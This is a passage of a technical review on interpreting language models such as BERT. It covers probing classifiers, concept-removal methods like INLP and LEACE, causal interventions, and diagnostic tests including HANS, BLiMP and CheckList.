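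Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested two probes on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For the probe trained directly to predict links between words, the share of links it got right (UUAS) fell by 15.4 points on average, though BERT still led the best baseline by 20.4 points. For the structural probe, they measured how well the predicted distances correlated with the true ones. BERT's lead over a baseline that uses only sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 scored slightly lower than a baseline that links each word to the next (0.580 against 0.584).

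They concluded that probes use meaning as well as grammar, but explicitly did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. Some of the drop in performance may come from unfamiliar input, because the probes had never seen invented words in training. It is also hard to explain BERT's remaining lead of 20.4 points by word meanings.

Later studies found that probes are much less accurate when related words are far apart. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separating the subject and verb by three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for links deep inside the syntax tree. Word predictability made little difference. This need not conflict with the results on invented words, because an unexpected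 real word still has a meaning and a usual part of speech that the model has learned.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) broke the score down by grammatical relation. Probes did best on relations with nearly fixed wording and worst on those that link clauses, such as "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". For BERT-base, the distances between related words and the variety of parent words together explained about 74% of the variation in score across 42 relations. The pattern held in four other models, the largest with six billion parameters.

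Vigneaux and colleagues see this as a limit on how abstractly the models represent grammar. It could also be a limit of the probe, which must fit every relation with one matrix. Either way, the probe tends to miss the links for which a reader most needs grammar, so an overall score of 80% does not mean that it finds 80% of every kind of link.

### Predicting hidden states from properties

Ordinary probes have trouble with correlated properties. Since many words have only one usual part of speech, a probe for parts of speech may really be reading the identity of the word. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this by reversing the direction. Their encoding probe predicts the hidden states from a list of known properties. They then leave out one group of properties, refit the probe and see how much worse it does:

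$$\text{contribution} = UV_{\text{without the group}} - UV_{\text{all}}, \qquad UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} .$$

$UV$ is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the hidden states that the probe fails to predict. It puts different properties on a common scale, which accuracy does not. In the speech model wav2vec2, for example, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But leaving out the speech sounds increased the encoding probe's error more than leaving out the speaker did.

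For BERT, leaving out the syntactic properties increased the error, and leaving out the words' static vectors increased it more. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes syntax beyond what word identity explains. However, their syntactic properties include the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. BERT adds position vectors to its input, so position could account for some of the increase in error without BERT encoding any grammar. Part-of-speech labels may also supply information about the words that the static vectors miss.

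The size of each contribution also depends on how many numbers describe the property. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the words' contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of what it had been. They therefore advise caution when ranking properties against each other, and they trust comparisons of the same property across models more.

### Do word vectors contain the meanings that probes predict?

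Researchers have applied the same logic to meaning. In property inference, a regression model predicts from a word's vector which properties people associate with the word, such as "bird" for "raven" or how bright the sun is. If it succeeds, researchers often conclude that the vector encodes those properties. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *Prediction is not Explanation*, and Abdelhalim and colleagues repeat the argument in their 2026 paper, which reports the results below. All the word vectors come from BERT's layer 0.

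The McRae and Buchanan collections list properties of words, and their score (F1) compares the model's ten best guesses with the list. Binder contains ratings of 534 words on 62 properties, and its score is a rank correlation. As a control, the researchers shuffled the properties among the words. They also estimated the best possible score for each version by predicting the properties from themselves.

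| Collection | Real properties | Best possible | Shuffled properties | Best possible, shuffled | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Shuffling the properties removed about 60% of the score for McRae and Binder and two thirds for Buchanan, so the table does not support Abdelhalim and colleagues' statement that the shuffled properties reached "nearly the same scores" as the real ones. A model can probably reach the remaining 0.30 for Binder by learning only which properties are common or highly rated in general, and nothing about the particular word, so a score of that size is not by itself evidence of meaning. The shuffled score is therefore a baseline, much like a control task, and the real Binder properties exceed it by 0.44.

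Their other tests are not decisive either. Replacing the categories in McRae, such as "bird", with random ones lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23. But words in that collection average about 13 properties, and the researchers left the other properties intact, so a small drop was to be expected.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also checked whether a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same for the predicted properties as for the real ones. With real properties, the scores were 0.37 for McRae, 0.56 for Binder and 0.18 for Buchanan. With shuffled properties, they were 0.19, 0.19 and 0.02, which the researchers call competitive. But they tested on one tenth of the words at a time. If they looked for neighbours only within that tenth, guessing would score 10 out of about 53 (0.19) for McRae and Binder and 10 out of about 443 (0.02) for Buchanan, the same as the shuffled properties.

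Abdelhalim and colleagues are right that a high score alone does not show which properties a vector encodes. A vector that places "raven" near other birds helps predict every property that birds share, whether or not it represents any of them separately. Their stronger conclusion, that the scores reflect artifacts "rather than meaningful semantic content", conflicts with the large gap between the scores for real and shuffled properties. The experiments use layer 0, which contains no context, so they do not test what BERT's later hidden states represent.

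## Does a model use what a probe can read?

A successful probe shows that a property can be predicted from a model's hidden states, but the model may not use that property to make its own predictions. Interventions on the hidden states show that BERT does use some of the grammatical information that probes find in it. These interventions are hard to do cleanly because removing one property often damages others.

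### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every example, it couldn't help a model choose an answer. They trained other models on the same number of ordinary pairs, then trained probes to tell past from present tense using each model's sentence vectors.

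The probes detected tense equally well whether or not training had made it useless. For a BiLSTM that averaged its hidden states, probe accuracy was 82.8% when it had and 82.9% when it had not, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

Much of this information came from the pretrained GloVe word vectors the models started with. When a BiLSTM trained on the full data started from random vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, accuracy was similar whether or not tense had varied in training.

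The control was imperfect, because the automatic tense labels agreed with an existing set of labels only 89% of the time, so the data probably included some other tenses. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. The model received two strings of letters and had to decide whether both began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c", which had no bearing on the answer, into a random half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well when the model's vectors were smaller. Training may not remove irrelevant information when a model has spare capacity.

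None of these models was a transformer. But a transformer's residual connections carry each word's vector forward whatever the task, so there is little reason to expect transformers to contain less unused information.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by making it "forget" that property. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

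1. Train a linear probe to predict the part of speech from the hidden states.
2. Remove the direction that the probe relies on from every hidden state.
3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat, until a new probe does hardly better than always giving the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered hidden states and measure its accuracy.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original hidden states and compare.

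If $\theta$ is the probe's direction, step 2 replaces each hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{\theta \cdot h}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta .$$

Suppose a hidden state is (1, 3) and the probe uses only the second number, so $\theta$ is (0, 1). Removing this direction changes the hidden state to (1, 0). Every other word's hidden state now also has a zero in second place, so this probe can no longer distinguish the words. With more than two labels, the probe has one direction per label, and each round removes all of them. The technique is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

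The table gives the results for BERT-base in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly because they were visible in the input.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
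| Part of speech (12 labels) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing any of the first four properties did more harm than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of readable but unused information. Probes found them far more often than the most common label would allow, yet removing them from the last layer did no harm at all. (BERT may have used them in earlier layers.)

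Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy and importance for word prediction were uncorrelated (p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with six properties only a very strong correlation could have reached significance. The damage also always increased with the number of directions removed, which ranged from 22 to 738, so Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance.

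As a further check, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 93–97% for five properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

When they blanked out the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57%. Removing the directions for the 12 parts of speech lowered it to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55%. Accuracy fell most on function words. On conjunctions it fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one sentence, BERT now predicted "rotate" instead of "and". For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 820 directions from hidden states of only 768 numbers, which left nothing useful. Accuracy fell to 4.7%, the same as when they removed random directions.

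Removing a property did not always do the most harm in the layers where it was easiest to read. With the words visible, probes read parts of speech with over 80% accuracy in every layer, but removing part-of-speech information did by far the most harm in layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech in BERT's lower layers because probes could first read them there.

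### What else does the removal destroy?

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) object in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe rarely detects only the property it was trained to find. For example, a model's hidden states might consist of two numbers, the first encoding a person's profession and the second their gender. A classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first number and ignores gender. If profession and gender are correlated in the training data, a probe for gender will probably use both numbers, so its direction might be (1, 2) instead of (0, 1).

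Two people with the same profession are at (1, 3) and (1, −3). Removing the direction (1, 2) moves them to (−0.4, 0.2) and (2, −1). The classifier now assigns them different professions, so its answer depends on gender, which it did not use before the removal.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe for gender can rely partly on profession even when gender alone already gives perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes trained to separate the labels by the widest possible margin. If profession also separates the labels among the borderline cases, tilting the probe's direction toward profession widens the margin, so training produces the tilted probe.

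They also tested INLP on classifiers that should not depend on the property being removed. One was trained to detect whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Every training example had the same value for this property, so it could not help the classifier learn the task. INLP still eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, except when the data used for the removal contained no correlation between negation and contradiction. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from this drop that the classifier had relied on negation. Comparing with random directions would probably not prevent the mistake, since random directions usually contain less information about the task than the directions a tilted probe selects.

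Later methods remove much less. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the hidden states have the same average for every label. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and the method of the same name does so with the smallest possible change:

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $W$ rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ picks out the directions in which the labels' averages differ, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. A simpler method, mean projection, removes one direction per label, which is the difference between that label's average and the average of the rest.

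In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' experiments with all three methods. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which was 94.1% before removal.

| Property removed | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
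| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

With INLP, removing random directions now lowered accuracy more than removing the property's own directions in two of the three cases, so those two results are no evidence that BERT uses the property. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions instead of several hundred. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 93.7% or higher, and all three properties passed the test. BERT does seem to use them, but much of the large loss under INLP came from removing other information as well.

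The newer methods still do not fully answer Kumar and colleagues' objection. If one gender is more common in a profession, the average hidden states for the two genders also differ in what they encode about profession, so equalizing the averages removes some of that information too. A method called SPLINCE addresses this. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it blocks linear classifiers as LEACE does but preserves the covariance between the hidden states and the task's labels.

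### Changing a property instead of removing it

Another option is to change a property's value, for instance by making BERT's hidden state encode a plural subject instead of a singular one. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared such changes with removal. They scored each method with separately trained probes. Completeness ($C$) measures how fully the target property changed, and selectivity ($S$) how little another property did. Reliability combines them:

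$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

A method with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. Doing nothing would be perfectly selective but have low reliability.

Every method tested on subject-verb agreement in BERT traded one quality against the other, and none was reliable in all layers. Changing the property's value was far more reliable than removing the property, and the more reliable methods also had a larger effect on BERT's answers. Canby and colleagues conclude that the most serious objections apply mainly to removal. However, their scores come from probes, and they checked for side effects on only one other property, the number of a distracting noun. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and reports perfect completeness for a newer method.

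### How BERT uses grammatical number

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that requires a model to use grammatical number. In "The boy that holds the keys [blank] to the movies", BERT has to give "goes" a higher probability than "go" because "boy" is singular. They call an encoding functional if the model uses it for the task, and spurious if only a probe does.

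Probes can recover grammatical number almost perfectly from nouns and verbs. Lasri and colleagues used INLP to remove number from the subject or from the blanked-out verb. Accuracy on agreement fell, and it fell most in the layers where INLP removed the most information about number. Because number has only two values in English, each round of INLP removes a single direction, so it is less likely to cause the wholesale damage seen with grammatical relations.

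They also swapped the directions. Removing the verbs' number directions from the subject did no harm, nor did removing the nouns' number directions from the blanked-out verb. BERT therefore encodes number differently for nouns and verbs, and the harm in the main experiment depended on which directions were removed. A single probe trained on both nouns and verbs also read number almost perfectly. But removing its directions from the blanked-out verb had little effect, so the encoding it had found was largely spurious for that position.

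Removing the information from the subject did harm only up to layer 8, and removing it from the verb did harm only after layer 9. By then, the information had apparently moved from the subject to the verb.

### Readable directions that do not steer the model

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for the point in training at which a readable direction begins to affect the output. The study used six sizes of the Pythia language model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. There were four families of tasks with a designated correct answer. For every combination, Xun trained a linear probe to read a target variable, then added the probe's direction to the hidden state and measured the average change $e$ in the model's score for the correct answer. Equally large pushes in random directions gave a mean $\mu$ and a standard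 deviation $\sigma$ for comparison:

$$z = \frac{e - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

From step 1,000, the probes were almost perfect at every size, with an AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of at least 0.990. The models' own answers improved much more slowly, with the largest model's AUROC rising from 0.524 to 0.909. Pushing along the probe's direction had no clear effect ($z$ between −2 and 2) in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step. It was harmful in four of the others, all within the first 2,000 steps, and helpful in one. About two of the 48 would have a $z$ outside this range by chance.

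The study's subtitle is "Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal", but its results do not show these directions becoming causal, because none of the six models showed a clear effect at the last training step. The directions were already readable at the earliest step tested, when the models' own answers were close to chance, so the probes may have read something simple about the prompt. For the two largest models, the measurement noise exceeded the largest effect found anywhere in the study, so small effects remain possible. A repetition with two OLMo-2 models was consistent with these results, but Xun had decided in advance to call a result from so few sizes weak. The study gives good reason not to assume that a direction chosen for reading will also steer the model, though other directions might.

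In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters on 80 questions from CLadder, a test of causal reasoning. The evidence in these prompts contradicts common sense, such as a stipulation that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe on the hidden states recovered the answer supported by the evidence in at least 96.9% of cases for every model. The models' yes-or-no answers were right in only 35.0% to 52.5% of cases, and larger models did no better.

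Ding and Zhang then intervened in Qwen2.5-7B, using pairs of prompts that ask about opposite causal directions. They found the direction along which the hidden states differed most. Removing it shrank the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts by 96.3%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The large reduction is not very surprising, because removing the largest difference between two hidden states makes them more alike, whatever that difference represents. LEACE, which targets only what a linear classifier can learn about the label, shrank the difference in predictions by 21.6%.

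Pushing the hidden state along the causal direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Activation patching had more effect. Replacing the whole hidden state at the last token with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57.1% of 42 previously wrong answers. Replacements from random prompts did much worse. But a whole hidden state carries much more information than that direction, possibly including the other question's answer.

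The format of the question also made a large difference. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 with an ordinary yes-or-no question and 0.988 when it chose between options A and B for the direction of the arrow. The model may use the information for one kind of answer and not for another, although choosing an arrow may also be easier.

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels for their main probe were partly confounded with question format. They built stricter items that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. The probe and Qwen2.5-14B's yes-or-no answers were both right on all of these items, so the results support the probe but do not reproduce the gap between its accuracy and that of the model's answers.

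Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) give a smaller example in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*. They asked Gemma 3 4B to write introductions to research articles as a British or a Chinese academic. A probe identified the nationality with 96.8% accuracy, but they found no significant differences in the linguistic features of the full texts. The prompt named the nationality, so the probe could succeed as long as the model carried that information forward.

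### From probes to attention maps

A good probe score alone shows only that the hidden states contain extractable information about a property or something correlated with it. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be more informative, because a model can't use information that isn't there. That holds only if the probe was powerful enough to find the information had it been present.

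An intervention can support the stronger claim that the model's output on a particular task depends on what the researchers changed, if the change affects the output more than a random change of the same size and leaves other relevant properties mostly intact. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the property in an earlier layer or may read it in a way that a linear method does not alter.

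Attention maps have the same weakness as probe scores. Like a good probe, Clark and colleagues' direct-object head matches linguists' annotations, but the match doesn't show that the model depends on the head. An attention weight at least takes part in the computation, whereas the direction a probe finds may not.

Lasri and colleagues blocked attention in BERT to test how information about a subject's number reaches the verb that must agree with it. Blocking attention from the blanked-out verb to its subject had almost no effect in a single layer and lowered accuracy by only about 10% over a range of layers. Blocking attention from every token to the subject lowered accuracy by up to 40%. Most of the information about number therefore reached the verb through other words, and the attention weight between verb and subject does not show that route.

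## What do diagnostic tests of language models reveal?

Diagnostic tests reveal what a model does on inputs where an ability and a shortcut lead to different answers. They showed that BERT often relied on shortcuts where its benchmark scores suggested understanding, and that much newer models still make mistakes on simple questions containing "not". But a model can also fail because of how a question is worded, or succeed because the test is flawed, so these tests need controls as much as probes and attention maps do.

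Matching verbs to their subjects means choosing the right verb form whatever nouns come between them. An attention map or a probe can't establish that a model does this, because a model may carry information that it doesn't use. An ordinary test score can't either if the subject is usually the nearest noun, because a model can then score well by always picking that noun. Establishing it requires a diagnostic test that includes sentences where the nearest noun is the wrong choice.

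The 2020 survey by Rogers and colleagues ends with a call for diagnostic tests. They noted that BERT used shallow heuristics in several tasks, and saw no reason why it would not learn a shortcut that the data offers. They warned that harder data sets were unlikely to appear unless the field valued them as much as new models. They also wanted tests that cover the full range of linguistic competence and ideally measure a model's sensitivity as well as its errors. Their priorities also included teaching models to reason and finding out which knowledge a model uses when it makes a prediction, and they did not want testing to replace work on the model's internals.

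### A test built around a shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a large training set, they counted 2,158 examples where the second sentence used only words from the first and did follow from it, and only 261 where it did not follow. A model could therefore do well by assuming that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first.

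Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs in which this assumption, or a narrower version of it, is right half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT scored about 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS it was almost always right when the second sentence followed from the first, and far below chance when it did not. It got 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object. Crowd workers got only 76% of HANS right, but they did equally well on both kinds of pair, so they were probably not using the shortcut.

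BERT had done well on tests that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think that BERT had the information it needed, but that training on MNLI did little to make the model use it.

When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. To check whether it had merely memorized the templates, they left some sentence types out of the added examples. BERT handled several of the missing types, but it scored 0% on passives where the second sentence followed from the first. The added data still contained many passives where the second sentence did not follow, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut.

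BERT still relies on word overlap as a shortcut. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading. A method for finding and counteracting shortcuts raised the score on those pairs to 54.3%, though results varied widely between training runs.

Newer tests can contain the same flaw. *JustLogic* (2025) tests whether a model can tell if a statement is true, false or uncertain given a paragraph. The true and false statements come from the paragraph's argument and the uncertain ones from elsewhere, so a rule based only on word overlap scores 71.8%. On two subsets where the rule can't help, GPT-5.5 scored 85.1% and 83.2%, not far below its overall 88.8%. GPT-4o fell from 65.6% to 51.0% and 55.1%, so the flaw had made it look much better than it was.

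### Agreement, role reversal and negation

Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, blanked out the main verb in sentences such as "the game that the guards hate is bad" and compared BERT's scores for "is" and "are". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "guards", would choose "are". On Wikipedia sentences with one to four distracting nouns, BERT was right 96% to 97% of the time.

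BERT had trained on Wikipedia, so it might have seen these sentences before. Goldberg therefore also used nonsense sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the content words. BERT-base got 83% of these right and BERT-large 80%, compared with about 74% for an earlier recurrent network, though the comparison is loose because BERT could also see the words after the verb. Memorization can't explain those scores, but the drop from the original sentences suggests that BERT relied partly on meaning, as people do. *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (Lasri, Seminck and colleagues, 2022) found that both BERT and humans make more agreement errors in nonsense sentences, and that the effect is stronger for BERT. Such errors are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the agreement rule.

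One test in Ettinger's psycholinguistic suite swaps two people's roles. "Served" is a natural ending for "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served", but not if the customer and the waitress trade places. BERT-base gave the ending a higher probability in the right order for 75.0% of items, and BERT-large did so for 86.4%. The difference was often small, exceeding 0.01 for only 31.8% of items with BERT-base and 43.2% with BERT-large. Among people, the average difference in how often they chose the ending was 0.233.

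*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) found that who did what to whom affected people's judgments of how similar two sentences are more than it affected the similarity of language models' hidden states. The study compared hidden states as a whole, so a model might still use this information when it predicts a word.

The most striking result came from the negation test, in which both BERT models gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" after "A robin is a" and also after "A robin is not a". Across all items of this type, they gave the true ending the higher probability in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negative ones.

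This shows that BERT's predictions failed to account for "not" in these sentences. But BERT learned to predict what people write, and hardly anyone writes that a robin is not a tree. In the psycholinguistic experiment behind this test, people's early brain responses also failed to adjust to the negation, although people know that robins are birds. With sentences that people might say, such as one about smokers who find that quitting isn't very easy, BERT-large gave the true ending a higher probability in all the negative cases, and BERT-base did so in 87.5%. The test included very few of these sentences, and Ettinger suspects that BERT did better on them because similar statements are common in its training data.

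A chat model is supposed to answer a question with a true answer, not just a likely continuation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study of GPT-3 and similar models, in which larger models were often no better at negation, or even worse, until instruction tuning helped. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models with pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second question. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation. When the negation was added, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. Size did help within the Gemma 3 family, where the share of repeated answers fell from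 60.9% for the smallest model to 37.4% for the largest.

These are odd questions, and a model might treat "not" as a mistake and answer the question the user seems to have meant. The test can't fully distinguish this from a failure to process negation, or show what mechanism produces the repeated answer. Yoon and colleagues therefore also intervened inside four of the open models. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" influenced the answer mainly through other words, such as "the capital of", and very little through direct attention from the end of the prompt. Some heads that normally retrieve the original answer attended less to "Spain" when the question contained a negation. When Yoon and colleagues restored what these heads had taken from "Spain", the model's preference for "Madrid" rose again. They conclude that the model repeats its answer when this suppression is too weak.

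### Minimal pairs on a large scale

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, used templates written by linguists to generate 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each. One pair is "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence $g$ a higher probability than the unacceptable sentence $b$:

$$\log P(g) > \log P(b), \qquad \log P(s) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

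Here $x_t$ is token $t$ of the sentence, and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The test needs no trained classifier, so it avoids the question of how much a probe has learned for itself. But a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so the two sentences have to match in both.

GPT-2 scored 81.5%, compared with 88.6% for individual people and 61.2% for a model that only counts sequences of up to five words. GPT-2 was near-perfect on pairs like the one above and much weaker on others, such as pairs containing "ever", a word that normally needs a negation or a question.

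*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP for using sentences that are implausible and too similar in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had already addressed the first criticism. "Sam ran around some glaciers" is strange, but the other sentence in its pair is equally strange, so the strangeness can't explain why a model prefers one of them. The lack of variety is harder to dismiss, because a model could do well on 1,000 similar sentences and fail on others that follow the same rule.

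*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) started from natural sentences instead. Its pairs cover words like "ever" and "anymore" in 33 languages, as in "She does not drink milk anymore" and "She drinks milk anymore". On the 212 English pairs, all twelve multilingual models scored between 98% and 99%. The models did worse in languages with less training text, and on pairs that could not be solved from short word sequences alone. Some of the easier pairs may therefore test familiarity with common phrases more than grammar.

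Large chat models now do very well on BLiMP. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 348 BLiMP pairs and asked which sentence in each was better. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did.

But for 19 of these pairs, no more than half of the judges had chosen the supposedly correct sentence. For example, they split evenly on a pair in which "James is pleasant to flee from" is labeled acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" unacceptable. Where people did not support the label, the models disagreed with it on only 9% to 20% of pairs, while a single human judge disagreed on 47%. The models may have learned textbook grammar better than crowd workers have, or they may have been trained on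 BLiMP, which has been public since 2019. These results don't show which explanation is right.

Tang and Qu found that using language models to check the items in new tests makes the tests too easy. Among pairs that most people accepted, ten smaller open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those that Gemini flagged as faulty than on the rest. Removing every pair that Gemini flagged raised the open models' scores by 5.6 points. This filtering removes many of the items that people get right but models get wrong.

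Leaked test items can be replaced with new ones. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt all 67 sets with different words. Seven open models with up to 72 billion parameters scored 75.7–78.6% with common words and 73.9–77.7% with very rare ones. Since GPT-2 had scored 81.5% on the original, the new pairs are probably harder or contain more errors. Rare words lowered scores most where a model has to know something about a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object. Scores on agreement hardly fell, which suggests that the models have learned agreement as a general rule.

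The same study shows that a model's score can depend heavily on how researchers test it. Gemma-4-E4B got 78.3% of the common-word pairs right when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities. When they asked the model whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes", it got only 56.4%, close to chance. The second method alone would have missed the model's clear preference. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian counterpart of BLiMP, notes that adjusting for length and word frequency can also change the results.

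*Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models follow a stated definition of "not". It uses artificially generated problems so that researchers can replace them as models improve, though this makes the problems somewhat less realistic.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool based on the software engineering practice of testing what a program does without looking at its code. CheckList prompts users to list the abilities a task requires and to write three kinds of test for each. A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers. An invariance test makes a change to the input that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline should not make a model rate the message as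 more positive.

One test of sentiment models uses negated sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which should count as positive or neutral. Sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on 90% to 100% of these sentences, BERT on 84.8% and RoBERTa on 7.2%. BERT's score of 92.7% on a standard sentiment benchmark had not revealed this problem.

A test's label in the study can be misleading about why a model fails. BERT failed 98.4% of the tests with neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", which Ribeiro and colleagues list under negation. But it also failed 94.6% of the tests with neutral sentences that contain no negation, such as "The company is Australian", so its trouble was mostly with neutral sentences in general.

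Researchers later applied similar tests to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports an average failure rate of 18% across 36 kinds of change, with GPT-4 lowest at 14%. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports that in a manual check of 937 apparent failures, 0% to 70% were false alarms, depending on the test and the task. A false alarm can occur when an automatic change alters the meaning of a text, so the model is right to change its answer. All three models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

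### Beliefs and facts

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, August 2026) shows in more detail how far a result can depend on phrasing. Nguyen and Salim gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The models could answer yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, because the question is about what the user believes, not whether X is true. Of the 1,000 statements used as X, half were true and half were false.

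Earlier work had found that models often deny the belief when the statement is false. Nguyen and Salim repeated the test with 18 different expressions and measured the gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on true statements} - \text{accuracy on false statements}.$$

The average gap across the models was 28 points for "believe", 50 points for "vaguely remember" and −14 points for "seriously doubt". With "I am 80% confident", the five largest models were right on at least 73% of false statements. With "100% confident", their accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points. Conclusions about these models therefore depend heavily on which expression a researcher tests.

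The figure for "vaguely remember" may overstate the problem, because "remember that" normally implies the statement is true. Someone who says no to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" might reasonably mean there is nothing to remember. This objection does not apply to "believe".

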